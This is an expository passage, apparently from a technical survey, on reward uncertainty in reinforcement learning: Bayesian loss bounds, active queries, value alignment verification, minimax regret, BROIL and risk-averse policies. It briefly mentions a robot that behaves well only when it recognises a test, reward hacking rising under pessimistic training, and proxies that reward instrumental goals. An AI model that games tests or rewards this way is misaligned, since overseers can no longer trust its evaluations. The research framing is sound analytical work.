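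This bound needs no prior and no value of c. But it does need an optimal demonstrator and accurate feature counts, which a program has to estimate from complete demonstrations. Syed and Schapire (2008) limited the effect of the estimation error for certain learning algorithms. With m demonstrations and n features, their result gives

ε = 3/(1 − γ) · √((2/m)·ln(2n/ζ))

Halving this bound requires four times as many demonstrations.

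### Tests on grids and a driving simulator

In 2017, Brown and Niekum tested their method on 200 random 9-by-9 grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain types with unknown rewards, and a move went sideways 30 percent of the time. The table shows the average bounds for policies learned with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with γ = 0.9.

| Bound on the loss | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
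|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, 95th percentile | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Posterior, 99th percentile | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

Brown and Niekum calculate that the older bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94. The formula above gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration, not 142.59, which reduces the number needed to about 11,800. Both single-demonstration values are uninformative, because the rewards of any two cells differ by at most 1 and so no policy can lose more than 10. Across a range of policies, the posterior bounds were often about four times tighter than the worst-case feature-count bound, a smaller advantage than they had over the older bound.

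The 95th-percentile bound was at least as high as the true loss in 98 percent of the grids, and the 99th-percentile bound was in all of them. But the true weights came from the prior distribution, the program was given the relevant features, and the demonstrations were perfect. Under those conditions, a correctly computed 95 percent bound has to hold about 95 percent of the time or more, so the result mainly confirms that the computation works.

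In the driving test, a program received one 100-step demonstration in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road. The program then had to rank three policies.

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound | Posterior bound, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
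| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranks the policy that seeks collisions above the safe one. The demonstrator used all the lanes and the safe policy mostly uses one, so they differ most in lane use, and the worst-case reward depends only on that. Collisions happen less often, so they produce a smaller gap. The posterior bound ranks the policies correctly because it accounts for the demonstrator's individual choices, and a driver who cared only about lanes would be unlikely to avoid every car.

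Brown and Niekum also used the bound to improve a policy. In a small grid with white and red cells, one demonstration showed that red was worse than white but not by how much. The policy that was best under the most likely reward treated red as only slightly worse. Starting from this policy, a hill-climbing program tried changing the action in each state, kept the single change that most reduced the 99th-percentile loss, and repeated this until no change helped. The final policy avoided red cells, which limits the loss if red is much worse than white. Hill climbing can get stuck at a policy that no single change improves. It also tends to select policies whose losses happen to be small on the sampled rewards, so the final policy needs a new bound from fresh samples.

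### When the assumptions are wrong

The guarantee depends on the prior, the features and the model of the demonstrator. Brown and Niekum tested the demonstrator model with demonstrators who took a random action 20 percent of the time. With c between 1 and 10, the bounds were highly accurate and tighter than the worst-case bound. With c = 50, the bounds were often below the true loss, because the program treated mistakes as deliberate choices. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations.

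In the workshop robot example, suppose the owner acts at random 20 percent of the time. An owner with the weight −6 on noise then moves to the yard by accident 10 percent of the time, so after seeing one move, the robot should give −6 a probability of 10 percent. It calculates 6 percent with c = 10 and about one in a million with c = 50. Going to the yard loses 5.3 in scaled units if the weight is −6 and nothing if it is −1. At δ = 0.05, the bound on this loss is therefore 5.3 with c = 10 but zero with c = 50.

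Some errors in c are less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, in a closely related model, misjudging an expert's randomness is equivalent to rescaling the reward, which leaves the best policy unchanged. Brown and Niekum's method fixes the scale of the weights, so it cannot compensate for the error in this way. Also, no value of c exactly describes people who make costly mistakes as often as harmless ones.

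Estimating c from the same demonstrations only partly solves the problem, because behaviour alone generally cannot reveal both a person's reward and how they depart from it. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) attributes this result to Armstrong and Mindermann. Trinh and colleagues suggest a separate calibration stage to measure how often a demonstrator errs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies the parameter from one human judgement to the next, giving less weight to those likely to be unreliable.

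A missing feature is harder to detect. If the owner also cares about wear on the robot's wheels and no feature records it, every sampled reward ignores it. The bound can then be close to zero however much the policy wears the wheels. The effect of the prior has been studied less. Brown and Niekum used a uniform prior throughout and left other choices to future work.

### Larger problems

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning has to find the optimal policy for every reward it considers, which takes more than ten hours of training per sample for an Atari game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) avoids this by using comparisons between demonstrations. The Bradley–Terry model needs only each demonstration's predicted return, which is a weighted sum of features that a neural network computes once. With 66 comparisons, an ordinary laptop sampled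 100,000 rewards in about five minutes. The method also estimates a policy's feature counts once, multiplies them by each sampled set of weights, and uses the results to set a lower bound on the policy's return. A bound on regret would still require finding the best policy under every sampled reward.

In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) instead learn a distribution over Q* and calculate the rewards from it, which takes one step rather than a full search for the optimal policy. In 100 random grids, they checked how often a state's true reward fell within each method's 90 percent interval. The rate was 90 percent for their method, 89 percent for a slow but accurate sampler, and 52 percent for AVRIL, an earlier fast approximation. A loss bound based on AVRIL's posterior could therefore be far too low even with the right prior, features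 and value of c. Their method also learned to play two Atari games from raw pixels, but the evidence that its reward intervals are accurate comes from the grids.

Their results also show that a good policy can have a poor bound. On a scale where a random policy's true return is 0 and the best policy's is 100, the best policy averaged −4.1 over the worst 10 percent of reward functions in the posterior. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy was not chosen to avoid cells whose rewards remained uncertain.

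### When a robot has seen enough

People often find it hard to tell from a robot's policy or learned reward whether the robot needs more teaching. Trinh and colleagues have the robot decide instead. After each demonstration, the robot samples rewards again, finds the best policy under the most probable one, and calculates a bound on that policy's normalised regret. It stops requesting demonstrations when the bound is no higher than the user's tolerance.

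They compared this rule with two simpler ones: stopping when the policy has not changed for several demonstrations, and stopping when it matches every demonstration in a held-out set. In a grid world and a driving task, their rule was nearly always right and needed at least 25 percent fewer demonstrations than the held-out rule. Stopping when the policy had not changed took slightly fewer demonstrations in these tasks but led to many more errors, because a policy also stays the same when successive demonstrations convey the same information. The older sampling bounds were far from practical, since for a tolerance of 10 percent, Abbeel and Ng's would have required 1.6 million demonstrations and Syed and Schapire's 3.7 million.

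The rule still worked when the demonstrator made some mistakes. The robot stopped too early less than 5 percent of the time until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal. In a study with 11 people, 14 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal in the grid and 8 percent in the driving task. The robot needed demonstrations in only 22 and 25 percent of the states, respectively, compared with 45 to 69 percent under the other rules. Participants gave the resulting policies higher average ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant.

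Checking the bound after every demonstration adds a small risk that the robot stops too early, because each new set of sampled rewards has its own probability ζ of giving too low a bound. A smaller ζ reduces this risk but requires more samples.

Trinh and colleagues also offer a version for users who already have a safe policy. The robot stops when it is confident of improving on that policy's return by a chosen percentage. Like a fixed minimum return, this percentage makes sense only when zero return has a fixed meaning. The percentage also changes sign if the safe policy's return is negative.

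A robot can learn faster by choosing where it needs help. Trinh and colleagues had it request a demonstration from the state with the highest bound on its loss, which reduced the number of states needed by about 13 percent. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, identify a weakness in this approach. A high loss from one state may result from a bad choice several steps later, where a demonstration would be more useful. Their alternative selects the demonstration that should reveal most about whether the robot's actions are within the tolerance. They prove that the expected number of queries needed to reach P(regret ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ is at most

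4hA²(A − 1)³S / (δ·(1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²)

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and h a limit on the initial uncertainty about which actions are good enough. It is the first such guarantee for demonstrators who make mistakes, although it assumes that β is known.

The guarantee allows far more queries than the method needs in practice. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.5 trillion queries. In experiments on a grid of 100 cells with β = 4, a variant that gives more weight to frequently visited states met the same ε and δ within 50 queries. The proof mainly shows that the robot eventually stops asking, which some other rules do not guarantee. One earlier method requests demonstrations where the human's actions are hardest to predict. In a cell with no exit, every action is equally good, so the human's choices stay unpredictable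 and the robot keeps asking about that cell without learning anything.

A guarantee on the number of demonstrations does not necessarily bound a policy's loss. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how many samples a method needs to find a reward that makes the demonstrated policy optimal. Other policies may also be optimal under that reward, and the theorem does not bound their loss under the true reward.

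### A short test of alignment

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) study how a person could test whether a robot that has already learned its policy is aligned. They call a policy ε-aligned if its regret is at most ε from every state. This is stricter than limiting its average regret over the starting states. A good test has few questions and rarely passes a misaligned robot.

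Their exact test assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it acts optimally for some reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of the same features as the human's. Let w′ be the robot's weights. For each state s, let a be an action that is optimal for the human and b one that is not. Φ(s, a) is the vector of discounted feature counts from taking a and then following the human's best policy. The robot is aligned if

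w′·(Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every such state and pair of actions. The strict inequality excludes the reward that is zero everywhere. A linear program then removes the inequalities that follow from the others.

For an owner with weights of 1 on output and −1 on noise, the workshop example gives two inequalities. If o and v are the robot's weights on output and noise, 1.7o + 0.9v > 0 ensures that it leaves the workshop, and 5.7o + 1.9v > 0 ensures that it stays in the yard. A robot with weights of 1 and −2 fails the first inequality, so it stays in the workshop. A robot with weights of −1 and 4 has the wrong sign on both, but it correctly passes in this environment because it still goes to the yard and works there. In a building with a noisy room where no work gets done, the same robot would go to that room.

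The tester can check the inequalities by asking for the robot's weights, its rewards, its estimates of future return or its preferences between courses of action. Two preference questions were enough in one grid, where a robot had to reach a goal on an island without entering the water. If the tester can only ask what the robot would do in a given state, no finite set of answers proves exact alignment, because the robot might act differently the next time. Brown and colleagues offer approximate tests for this case. The most accurate one asks what the robot would do in the states along a few especially informative routes.

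Most people cannwrite down their own reward weights, so a program can instead collect their preferences between pairs of outcomes and keep only the comparisons that add information. In a driving simulator with an artificial human, one test of six questions, selected from 100 comparisons, classified every robot correctly. In a pilot study, a test built from real people's preferences was 72 percent accurate.

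Brown and colleagues also prove that two specially designed environments are enough to verify ε-alignment across every environment with the same states and human reward. The tester must know that reward, be able to build any environment, and see the robot's entire policy in both environments. The result assumes that the robot is rational, which ties its behaviour everywhere to a single reward. Without a comparable assumption, a test gives no evidence about untested situations, and a robot that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass without being aligned. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that benchmarks and other finite behavioural tests of language models have this limitation.

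Brown has since listed "unit tests" for rewards and policies among the goals of this research. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a score for checking a reward function before a policy is trained on it. The score measures how closely the reward function's ranking of behaviours matches a person's. It does not require the true reward, and potential shaping does not affect it. In a study of 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, access to the score led to significantly better choices of reward function. Unlike Brown and Niekum's bound, the score does not give an upper limit on how much a policy trained on the chosen reward could lose.

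## Computing policies that hedge across possible rewards

Hill climbing can lower a policy's loss bound, but it may get stuck. The alternative is to consider all the possible rewards while computing the policy.

This is practical because the reward doesn't affect how often a given policy visits each state. An occupancy measure only has to balance: each state's total occupancy must equal its starting probability plus γ times the occupancy that leads into it. For the robot that can work in a workshop or a yard, let w be the occupancy of working in the workshop, m of moving to the yard, y of working in the yard and b of moving back. With γ = 0.9, the conditions are

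w + m = 1 + 0.9(w + b)

y + b = 0.9(m + y)

and no value may be negative. Staying in the workshop (w = 10) satisfies both equations. So does going to the yard (m = 1, y = 9), and so does any blend of the two. The conditions are linear, and so is the return under each possible reward, so linear programming suits the problem well. Grand-Clément also shows that a policy gains nothing by remembering the past. Whatever combination of returns it achieves across several rewards, a policy that depends only on the current state can achieve too. Both advantages require known transition probabilities. If transitions and rewards are uncertain together, even finding the worst-case return of one fixed policy can be NP-hard.

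Worst-case methods evaluate a policy as if an opponent picked the reward function, and the result depends on how often the opponent can pick. Suppose a robot does two jobs. One possible reward function gives 1 for the first job and 0 for the second, and the other does the reverse. Doing both jobs gives a total of 1 under either function. If the opponent could switch functions between jobs, the worst-case total would be 0, which neither function gives for the two jobs together. Huang and colleagues suspect that the planner in *Inverse Reward Design* is too pessimistic because it takes the worst case separately for each step or trajectory.

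### Minimax regret as a game

Regan and Boutilier treat minimax regret as a game with a single choice of reward. The system chooses a policy with occupancies u. The opponent then chooses a possible reward r and a rival policy with occupancies g, and tries to make the rival's lead as large as possible. The system's problem is to

minimise L, subject to rᵀg − rᵀu ≤ L for every possible reward r and every policy g

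Minimizing the largest regret is easy when there are only a few possible reward functions. A program calculates the best return under each one in advance, then finds the policy by solving a linear program. But users often give a lower and an upper bound for each individual reward instead. With 50 rewards, the possible reward functions then form a box with about 10¹⁵ corners, and the largest regret could occur at any of them.

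Regan and Boutilier avoid listing the corners by alternating between two calculations. The master problem finds the best policy against a short list of rewards. The subproblem then searches the whole set for the reward under which that policy loses most, and adds it to the list. The process ends when no reward in the set makes the policy lose more than the rewards already on the list do. The three-policy example, starting from R1 alone, takes two rounds.

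| Round | Rewards on the list | Best policy against the list | Largest regret on the list | Largest regret under any reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R1 | A | 0 | 262 (under R3) |
| 2 | R1, R3 | A with probability 9.7%, otherwise B | 27.1 | 27.1 |

The list never includes R2. The last two columns also give lower and upper bounds on the answer, which remain valid if the user stops early. In tests on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, the gap between them shrank quickly in the first rounds.

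Solving the subproblem takes most of the time. Finding the reward with the worst return for a fixed policy is a linear program, so maximin takes comparatively little computation. Finding the largest regret involves the product of two unknowns, the reward and the rival policy. Regan and Boutilier rewrite this problem as a program with a binary variable for every state and action, which they could solve only for small problems. In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2012) cite a proof by Xu and Mannor that computing minimax regret under reward uncertainty is NP-hard.

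One shortcut is to let the yes-or-no variables take fractional values. In Regan and Boutilier's tests, this caused an average error in minimax regret of well under 10 percent. The shortcut finds a possible reward that is bad for the policy, but a worse one may exist, so the calculated regret can be too low and never too high. It's good enough for choosing a policy or a question to ask, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on regret.

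Oh and Kim speed up the exact calculation. The opponent needs only rival policies that are optimal for some possible reward, and each is optimal throughout its own region of the reward set. Their algorithm moves from each region to its neighbours until it has found every region. The algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than an earlier method, but the number of regions can be very large.

### Asking about the rewards that matter

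Regan and Boutilier compute minimax regret mainly to decide what to ask the user. Each question has the form "is this reward at least b?", where b is the midpoint of the current bounds, so either answer halves the interval. People find it hard to put numbers on rewards, so an interviewer can rephrase the question as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble.

Suppose the robot knows that workshop work is worth 1 per step and that yard work is worth between 0 and 2. It could lose up to 10 by going to the yard instead of staying in the workshop. If the owner confirms that yard work is worth at least 1, the largest possible loss falls to 1. If the owner then confirms that it is worth at least 1.5, the largest possible loss falls to zero, and the robot can choose the yard without knowing the exact reward.

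The simplest way to choose questions is to ask about the reward with the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier prefer to multiply each width by the occupancy of that state and action, under either the current policy or the opponent's, and ask about the reward with the largest product. A reward that neither policy collects cannot change the regret between them, so this rule does not select it.

In tests with simulated users on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards, the preferred rule reduced the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. At that point, the reward intervals still had 68 percent of their original total length. Asking about the widest interval instead reduced the total length to 16 percent, but regret fell more slowly. With the preferred rule, the policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions were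 used to prove it.

A second test involved dividing computing resources between two servers, with 900 unknown rewards. Regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only about 106 of the rewards, or 12 percent. When the program planned with maximin instead, the same rule for choosing questions covered 68 percent of the rewards. The program used the fractional shortcut in this test, so its own regret figures may be slightly low. But regret under the true reward, which the researchers knew, also fell almost to zero.

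These experiments support the complaint that maximin is too cautious. On the random problems, the minimax-regret policies lost much less under the true reward than the maximin policies did. After the first few questions, they even had better worst-case returns, because the questions had removed more of the relevant uncertainty.

The method depends on users answering correctly. One mistaken "yes" can exclude the true reward, and later questions can't restore it. Users may also rate a state highly because it leads to good states, even though the question concerns only its immediate reward. Regan and Boutilier don't address this confusion and leave unreliable answers to future work.

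Sometimes the uncertainty resolves shortly before the policy is used, for instance when the prices of labour and parts become known. People may still need time to approve or practise each policy, so only a few can be ready. For such cases, *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) presents KAPS, an algorithm that finds the set of policies of a given size with the smallest worst-case regret, assuming the user then picks the most suitable policy from the set. In the three-policy example, the best single policy is B, with a worst-case regret of 30, but having both A and C ready reduces this to zero. In all the paper's benchmarks, adding the second policy reduced worst-case regret the most, often to nearly zero.

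KAPS can also compute a single policy, though it considers only policies that don't randomise. On a machine maintenance benchmark with 501 states and 18 possible combinations of costs, it found a policy and proved it optimal in nine seconds. An older exact method found an equally good policy but had not proved it optimal after five minutes. A simple shortcut, which solves the problem for each combination of costs and keeps the solution with the smallest worst-case regret, also found an equally good policy, but without a proof. KAPS improved on the shortcut in a taxi problem with unreliable passengers, where it reduced the largest regret from 21.3 to 12.5.

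### Maximin from an expert's behaviour

A user who can't answer questions may still be able to demonstrate the task. Huang and colleagues regard a reward as possible if the expert's return under it is within ε of the best achievable, and they compute the maximin policy over all such rewards. In their two-route example, the expert's route earns 100 or 70 depending on the reward, and the other always earns 90. With ε = 25, both rewards are possible because the expert's route earns at most 20 less than the best route. The maximin policy therefore takes the other route, which earns at least 90 rather than 70.

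The choice of ε determines how far maximin can depart from the expert. Blends of the two rewards are also possible, and a smaller ε excludes the ones under which the expert does worst. The expert's route earns at least 75 at ε = 15 and at least 90 at ε = 0, the same as the other route. In general, if the expert is exactly optimal and the environment stays the same, no policy has a better worst case than the expert's own, so the system can copy the expert. Maximin can improve on copying when the expert is imperfect or when the system must work in a new environment.

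To check whether a reward is possible, an ordinary planner computes the best policy for it and compares that policy's return with the expert's. If the expert falls short by more than ε, the comparison rules out this reward and many others at once. Huang and colleagues prove that an exact algorithm can find the maximin policy from such comparisons in polynomial time, but it is slow in practice. Their faster version plays the game repeatedly. In each round, the planner finds the best policy for the sum of all earlier rewards plus some random noise, and the opponent finds the possible reward that is worst for the earlier policies, also with noise. After T rounds, the system picks one of the T policies at random and follows it. The worst-case return of this mixture falls short of the best possible by at most

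k²(6 + 4√ln(1/ζ)) / √T

with probability at least 1 − 2ζ over the noise, where k is the number of features and each weight lies between −1 and 1. With five features and 95 percent confidence, the formula requires about 117,000 rounds to bring the shortfall down to 1. Javed and colleagues put the number of planning problems in practice in the hundreds, which is still too many when each one takes hours.

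In one experiment, an expert crossed a small grid with four types of terrain, and the system then had to cross a larger grid that added a fifth type. The maximin policy favoured the same terrain as the expert and completely avoided the new type. In another experiment, the system had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with two unfamiliar blocks, one blue and one yellow, on opposite sides of the track. The first expert saw only the blue block and kept away from it. After learning from this expert alone, the system avoided both blocks. A second expert saw only the yellow block and moved freely past it. With both sets of demonstrations, the system learned that it could pass the yellow block. The two experts worked in different environments, which is fine as long as the same reward weights apply in both.

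Such caution can sacrifice a lot of reward. Suppose that crossing some unfamiliar terrain yields a reward anywhere from −1 to +1, and that a detour yields −0.5. Maximin takes the detour, because −0.5 is better than −1, even if the chance of harm is one in a thousand. Minimax regret also counts the reward that the detour might forgo. The detour's largest regret is 1.5, if crossing would have yielded +1, while the largest regret from crossing is only 0.5, so minimax regret crosses. But it would still cross if harm were nearly certain, because it also ignores probabilities.

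### Balancing the mean and the tail

Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning, or BROIL, uses the probabilities. Brown and colleagues designed it to

maximise: λ × mean return + (1 − λ) × tail average

with λ between 0 and 1. In the three-policy example, A's mean is 8.5 higher than B's, but its average over the worst 10 percent is 125 lower. A is therefore better only if 8.5λ is greater than 125(1 − λ), which is why λ must exceed about 0.94. Mixing the two policies doesn't help here, because both terms change in a straight line as A's share rises, so the best policy switches directly from B to A.

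In a full decision problem, a linear program searches over occupancies. Suppose it has N equally likely sampled rewards r₁ to r_N, and s is the share of worst cases. For each reward, a variable zᵢ measures how far the return falls below a threshold σ, which the program also chooses:

maximise: λ · (1/N) Σ rᵢᵀu + (1 − λ) · (σ − (1/(sN)) Σ zᵢ)

subject to: zᵢ ≥ σ − rᵢᵀu and zᵢ ≥ 0 for every i, u ≥ 0, and the balance conditions on u

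Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop.

Their first experiment, in 2020, examined when a factory should replace machine parts. Replacement has a fairly predictable cost. Doing nothing is cheaper on average but has a small chance of causing very expensive damage, and this risk grows as the machine ages through four stages. The program drew 2,000 reward functions from an assumed distribution, without any demonstrations, and used the worst 1 percent as the tail. At λ = 1, the best policy never replaced anything. At λ = 0, it sometimes replaced parts in the second and third stages and always did so in the fourth. Intermediate values of λ gave much better tail averages with a slightly lower mean. However, the tail contained only 20 rewards, so the most cautious policies depended heavily on a few extreme samples.

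The second experiment used a grid of white and red cells. A single demonstration suggested that white was better than red, but not by how much, and it didn't cover the top right corner. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 rewards from the posterior and computed policies for the worst 5 percent. At λ = 0, the policy took a shortcut from the corner through a red cell, because some of the worst rewards heavily penalized white cells too, and a longer route crosses more of them.

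A second version of BROIL replaces each return with the difference between the policy's return and the demonstrator's, so costs that both incur cancel out. The demonstrator had visited only white cells, so a high cost for white no longer counted against the longer route, and the policy at λ = 0 avoided red entirely. As λ rose, the policy became more likely to take the shortcut.

This version is only as cautious as its demonstrator. If A is the demonstrator in the three-policy example, A's difference from itself is always zero, while B scores 30 less than A under R1, which has probability 0.6. B's average difference is −8.5 and its tail average is −30, so the program chooses A for every λ, even though A scores −200 under R3. The baseline prevents needless caution when the demonstrator is sensible, but it also hides any risk that the demonstrator takes.

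In the grid experiment, BROIL achieved better mean and tail performance than two earlier methods, including a maximin method that also measured its policy against the demonstrator. The maximin policy tried to match how often the demonstrator visited each type of cell, so it behaved erratically and did not always reach the exit quickly. But Brown and colleagues judged all the methods on the same posterior that BROIL had optimised, without choosing any reward as the true one. The result therefore shows that the optimisation works, but it doesn't show that the posterior was accurate.

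The posterior's accuracy matters more in the tail than near the mean. Bajgar and colleagues optimised the average over the worst 10 percent under several methods for computing a posterior. With each method, the policy's tail average improved and its mean fell. Policies from their fast method had lower tail averages than those from a slower, more accurate sampler. They take this as a sign that the fast method represents the tail of the posterior less well than the mean.

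### Larger problems

BROIL's linear program needs a list of states and known transition probabilities. In 2021, Javed and colleagues adapted the objective to policy gradients, methods that repeatedly try out a policy and adjust its parameters to increase its return. Their version scores each batch of trials under all the sampled rewards, finds the threshold σ, and gives more weight in the next adjustment to the rewards under which the current policy does badly. If the tail is the worst 5 percent and λ = 0.5, these rewards count for 0.5 + 0.5/0.05 = 10.5 each, and the others for 0.5. The extra scoring takes computing time but no additional trials.

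In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal across a plane with grey areas. Entering them had a 70 percent chance of being worth 40 or 50, a 20 percent chance of being worth nothing, and a 5 percent chance each of being worth −40 or −500. The average value was +5, but the average over the worst 10 percent was −270. At high values of λ the robot drove straight through the grey areas, and at low values it almost entirely avoided them. Training became unstable close to λ = 0, because so few of the possible rewards count there. The policy for λ = 0 had a worse mean and a worse tail average than the policy for λ = 0.2.

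Hedging sometimes improved ordinary performance as well. In another test, a robot was supposed to collect rubbish and stay out of a grey border, and had to learn this from three comparisons between demonstrations. The better demonstrations also spent more time on white floor, so the comparisons didn't show whether the owner cared about rubbish or white floor. A policy that optimised the mean of the posterior earned much of its reward by staying on white floor, and collected 1.6 pieces of rubbish per episode. The hedged policy also had to do well under the many possible rewards that gave white floor a negative value, and it collected 8.4 pieces. It spent 0.1 steps per episode in the grey border, compared with 1.2 for the policy that optimised the mean.

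The pattern was similar in an Atari boxing game, where the hedged policy scored 23.9 and the best of five other methods scored 1.7. The policy based on the mean reward concentrated on landing punches and ignored the risk of being hit. Javed and colleagues reported results for the best λ they tried, which was 0.8 in the rubbish test and 0.3 in the boxing test. A user who doesn't know the true reward can't choose λ this way, so the results show what hedging can achieve with a well-chosen λ.

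### Caution without safety rules

All these methods can hedge only against possibilities the designer has represented, for example as features or bounds. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2025) tried to produce caution in unfamiliar situations without telling the system which situations are dangerous or which actions are safe. They trained about 2,000 neural networks, each from a different random starting point, to predict rewards from the same data. The networks' predictions agree on familiar inputs because the data determine the answer, but they often differ on unfamiliar ones. This disagreement serves as an approximate posterior.

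To compute a policy, a program repeatedly draws N of the networks, picks the k that predict the worst results for the current policy, and adjusts the policy to do better under their average. This is Chen and Bowling's "k-of-N" criterion, a smoothed tail average. With N = 20 and k = 1, a policy's score is its expected return under the worst of 20 random rewards. Policy A scores about −100, since there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of the 20 is R3. B scores 63.6 and C scores 62. An exact average over the worst 5 percent would rank C above B, so k-of-N is slightly less cautious here.

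In the first task, the system receives an image of a handwritten digit and chooses among eleven actions. Ten of them name a digit and earn 1 if correct and 0 otherwise. The eleventh always earns 0.25. The researchers think of it as asking for help, although it isn't labeled that way for the system. After training, they tested the system on images of clothes and letters. A system that relied on a single network asked for help on less than 2 percent of the clothing images. A system using the 1-of-20 criterion asked for help on 89 percent of the clothing images and 68 percent of the letters. Most of the letters it treated as digits looked like digits, such as o and s. On real digits, it asked for help less than 2 percent of the time and its accuracy remained high.

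These rates come from computing a separate policy for each image, which lets the imagined opponent pick the worst networks for each one. When the program computed one policy for all the images together, the opponent had to pick the same networks for the whole set, and the rates fell to 29 percent for clothes and between 3 and 6 percent for letters. The ensemble, k and N were the same in both cases, so the scope of the opponent's choice accounts for the difference, which was threefold for clothes and larger for letters.

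In the second task, help was not available. Naming a higher digit earned more if correct and lost more if wrong. A correct 0 earned 1 and a wrong 0 lost 0.22, while a correct 9 earned 10 and a wrong 9 lost 1.22. More robust policies chose lower digits for unfamiliar images, which limits the loss from a mistake. A third task added a help action that earned a reward only when a signal was on. The robust policies often asked for help when the signal was on. When it was off, they never asked and again preferred lower digits. A rule such as "ask for help if the image is unfamiliar" would have failed in this task.

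The last task required planning. A simulated car earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points for leaving the road or hitting obstacles. During training, obstacles appeared only beside the road. When obstacles later appeared on the road, the ordinary policies kept driving at nearly full speed, because nothing in the data showed that hitting an obstacle there was bad. But some networks had generalised from the off-road collisions, which was enough for the robust policies to slow down and hit fewer obstacles.

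This caution requires enough training data. When the networks were trained on only 1 percent of the digit images, with some noise in the rewards, more robust settings did not make them ask for help more often. The networks had not yet learned that the eleventh action gives a small but reliable reward, so it looked as risky as the others. With 10 percent of the images, the robust settings had a stronger effect than with all of them.

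Mohammedalamen and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches the best k-of-N policy for the ensemble, but not that the ensemble contains anything close to the true reward. If all the networks make the same mistake, the system will be confidently wrong. The current version of the algorithm also stores a separate entry for each state and calculates returns exactly, so it does not yet scale to large problems.

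Newer methods save computation by adjusting the scores of individual actions or responses instead of running a full search over policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers each action's score in proportion to the disagreement within an ensemble and among simulated annotators. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a similar penalty to unfamiliar responses when a language model picks the best of several candidates. Scoring each action or response separately ignores the possibility that errors in different rewards will offset each other, which BROIL's linear program can exploit.

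*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead spreads a policy over the actions that are best under different possible rewards, in proportion to the probability of each reward. When used to train a small language model on mathematics problems with unreliable judges, this method was more robust to errors in the reward than pessimistic ensembles. Varied behaviour is useful when a system can make several attempts and keep the best, but it offers little protection when a single failure would do serious harm. In the three-policy example, the method would follow A with probability 95 percent and C with probability 5 percent, for an expected return of −187 under R3.

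Pessimism can also backfire if the system continues to learn. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first train on fixed data, with a penalty for departing from a reference policy, and then learn from new experience. In these experiments, a stronger penalty in the first stage led to more reward hacking, even though it should have made the second stage safer.

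## How wrong the reward can be before guarantees fail

Hedging across candidate rewards helps only if at least one of them is close to the true reward. How close it has to be depends on how we measure the error. Limiting the largest error guarantees a good policy, but limiting only the average error does not. Some proxy rewards have large errors and still do no harm.

### Small errors everywhere

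Suppose the proxy differs from the true reward by at most ε for every state and action. The discounted steps add up to 1/(1 − γ), so for any given policy the proxy return and the true return differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). The proxy may undervalue the truly best policy by that amount and overvalue the chosen policy by the same amount. If the planner finds the best policy for the proxy, then

regret ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

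With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the regret is at most 2. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the maximum return is 100, so the loss is at most 2 percent of that maximum. Without further assumptions, no tighter bound is possible. For example, a proxy might assign 0.50 to each of two jobs whose true rewards are 0.51 and 0.49. A system that always picks the worse job loses 0.02 per step, which adds up to 2 after discounting.

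The bound holds in every environment and does not require a model of human behaviour, but a commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a paper of the same name, calls it "horrible". One reason is that the bound grows with the length of the task even when the achievable return does not. If a task gives a single reward of 1 on completion, no policy can lose more than 1, so a bound of 2 is useless.

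An error can therefore be small relative to the largest reward and still be ruinous, if it is large relative to the best average reward the system can achieve. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a case in which reaching a goal earns a large reward M but is followed by a long wait. The proxy is correct except that it also gives M/20 at an instrumental goal, a state useful only as a step towards the real one. Suppose M is 100 and the system can reach the real goal once every 100 steps. Pursuing it earns an average of 1 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step from the proxy and no true reward.

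The bound can also be far too pessimistic. The potential shaping in the workshop example, which added 4.5 for moving to the yard, changes one of the rewards by 5. At γ = 0.9, the bound on regret is 100, but shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, so the actual regret is zero.

### Average errors and coverage

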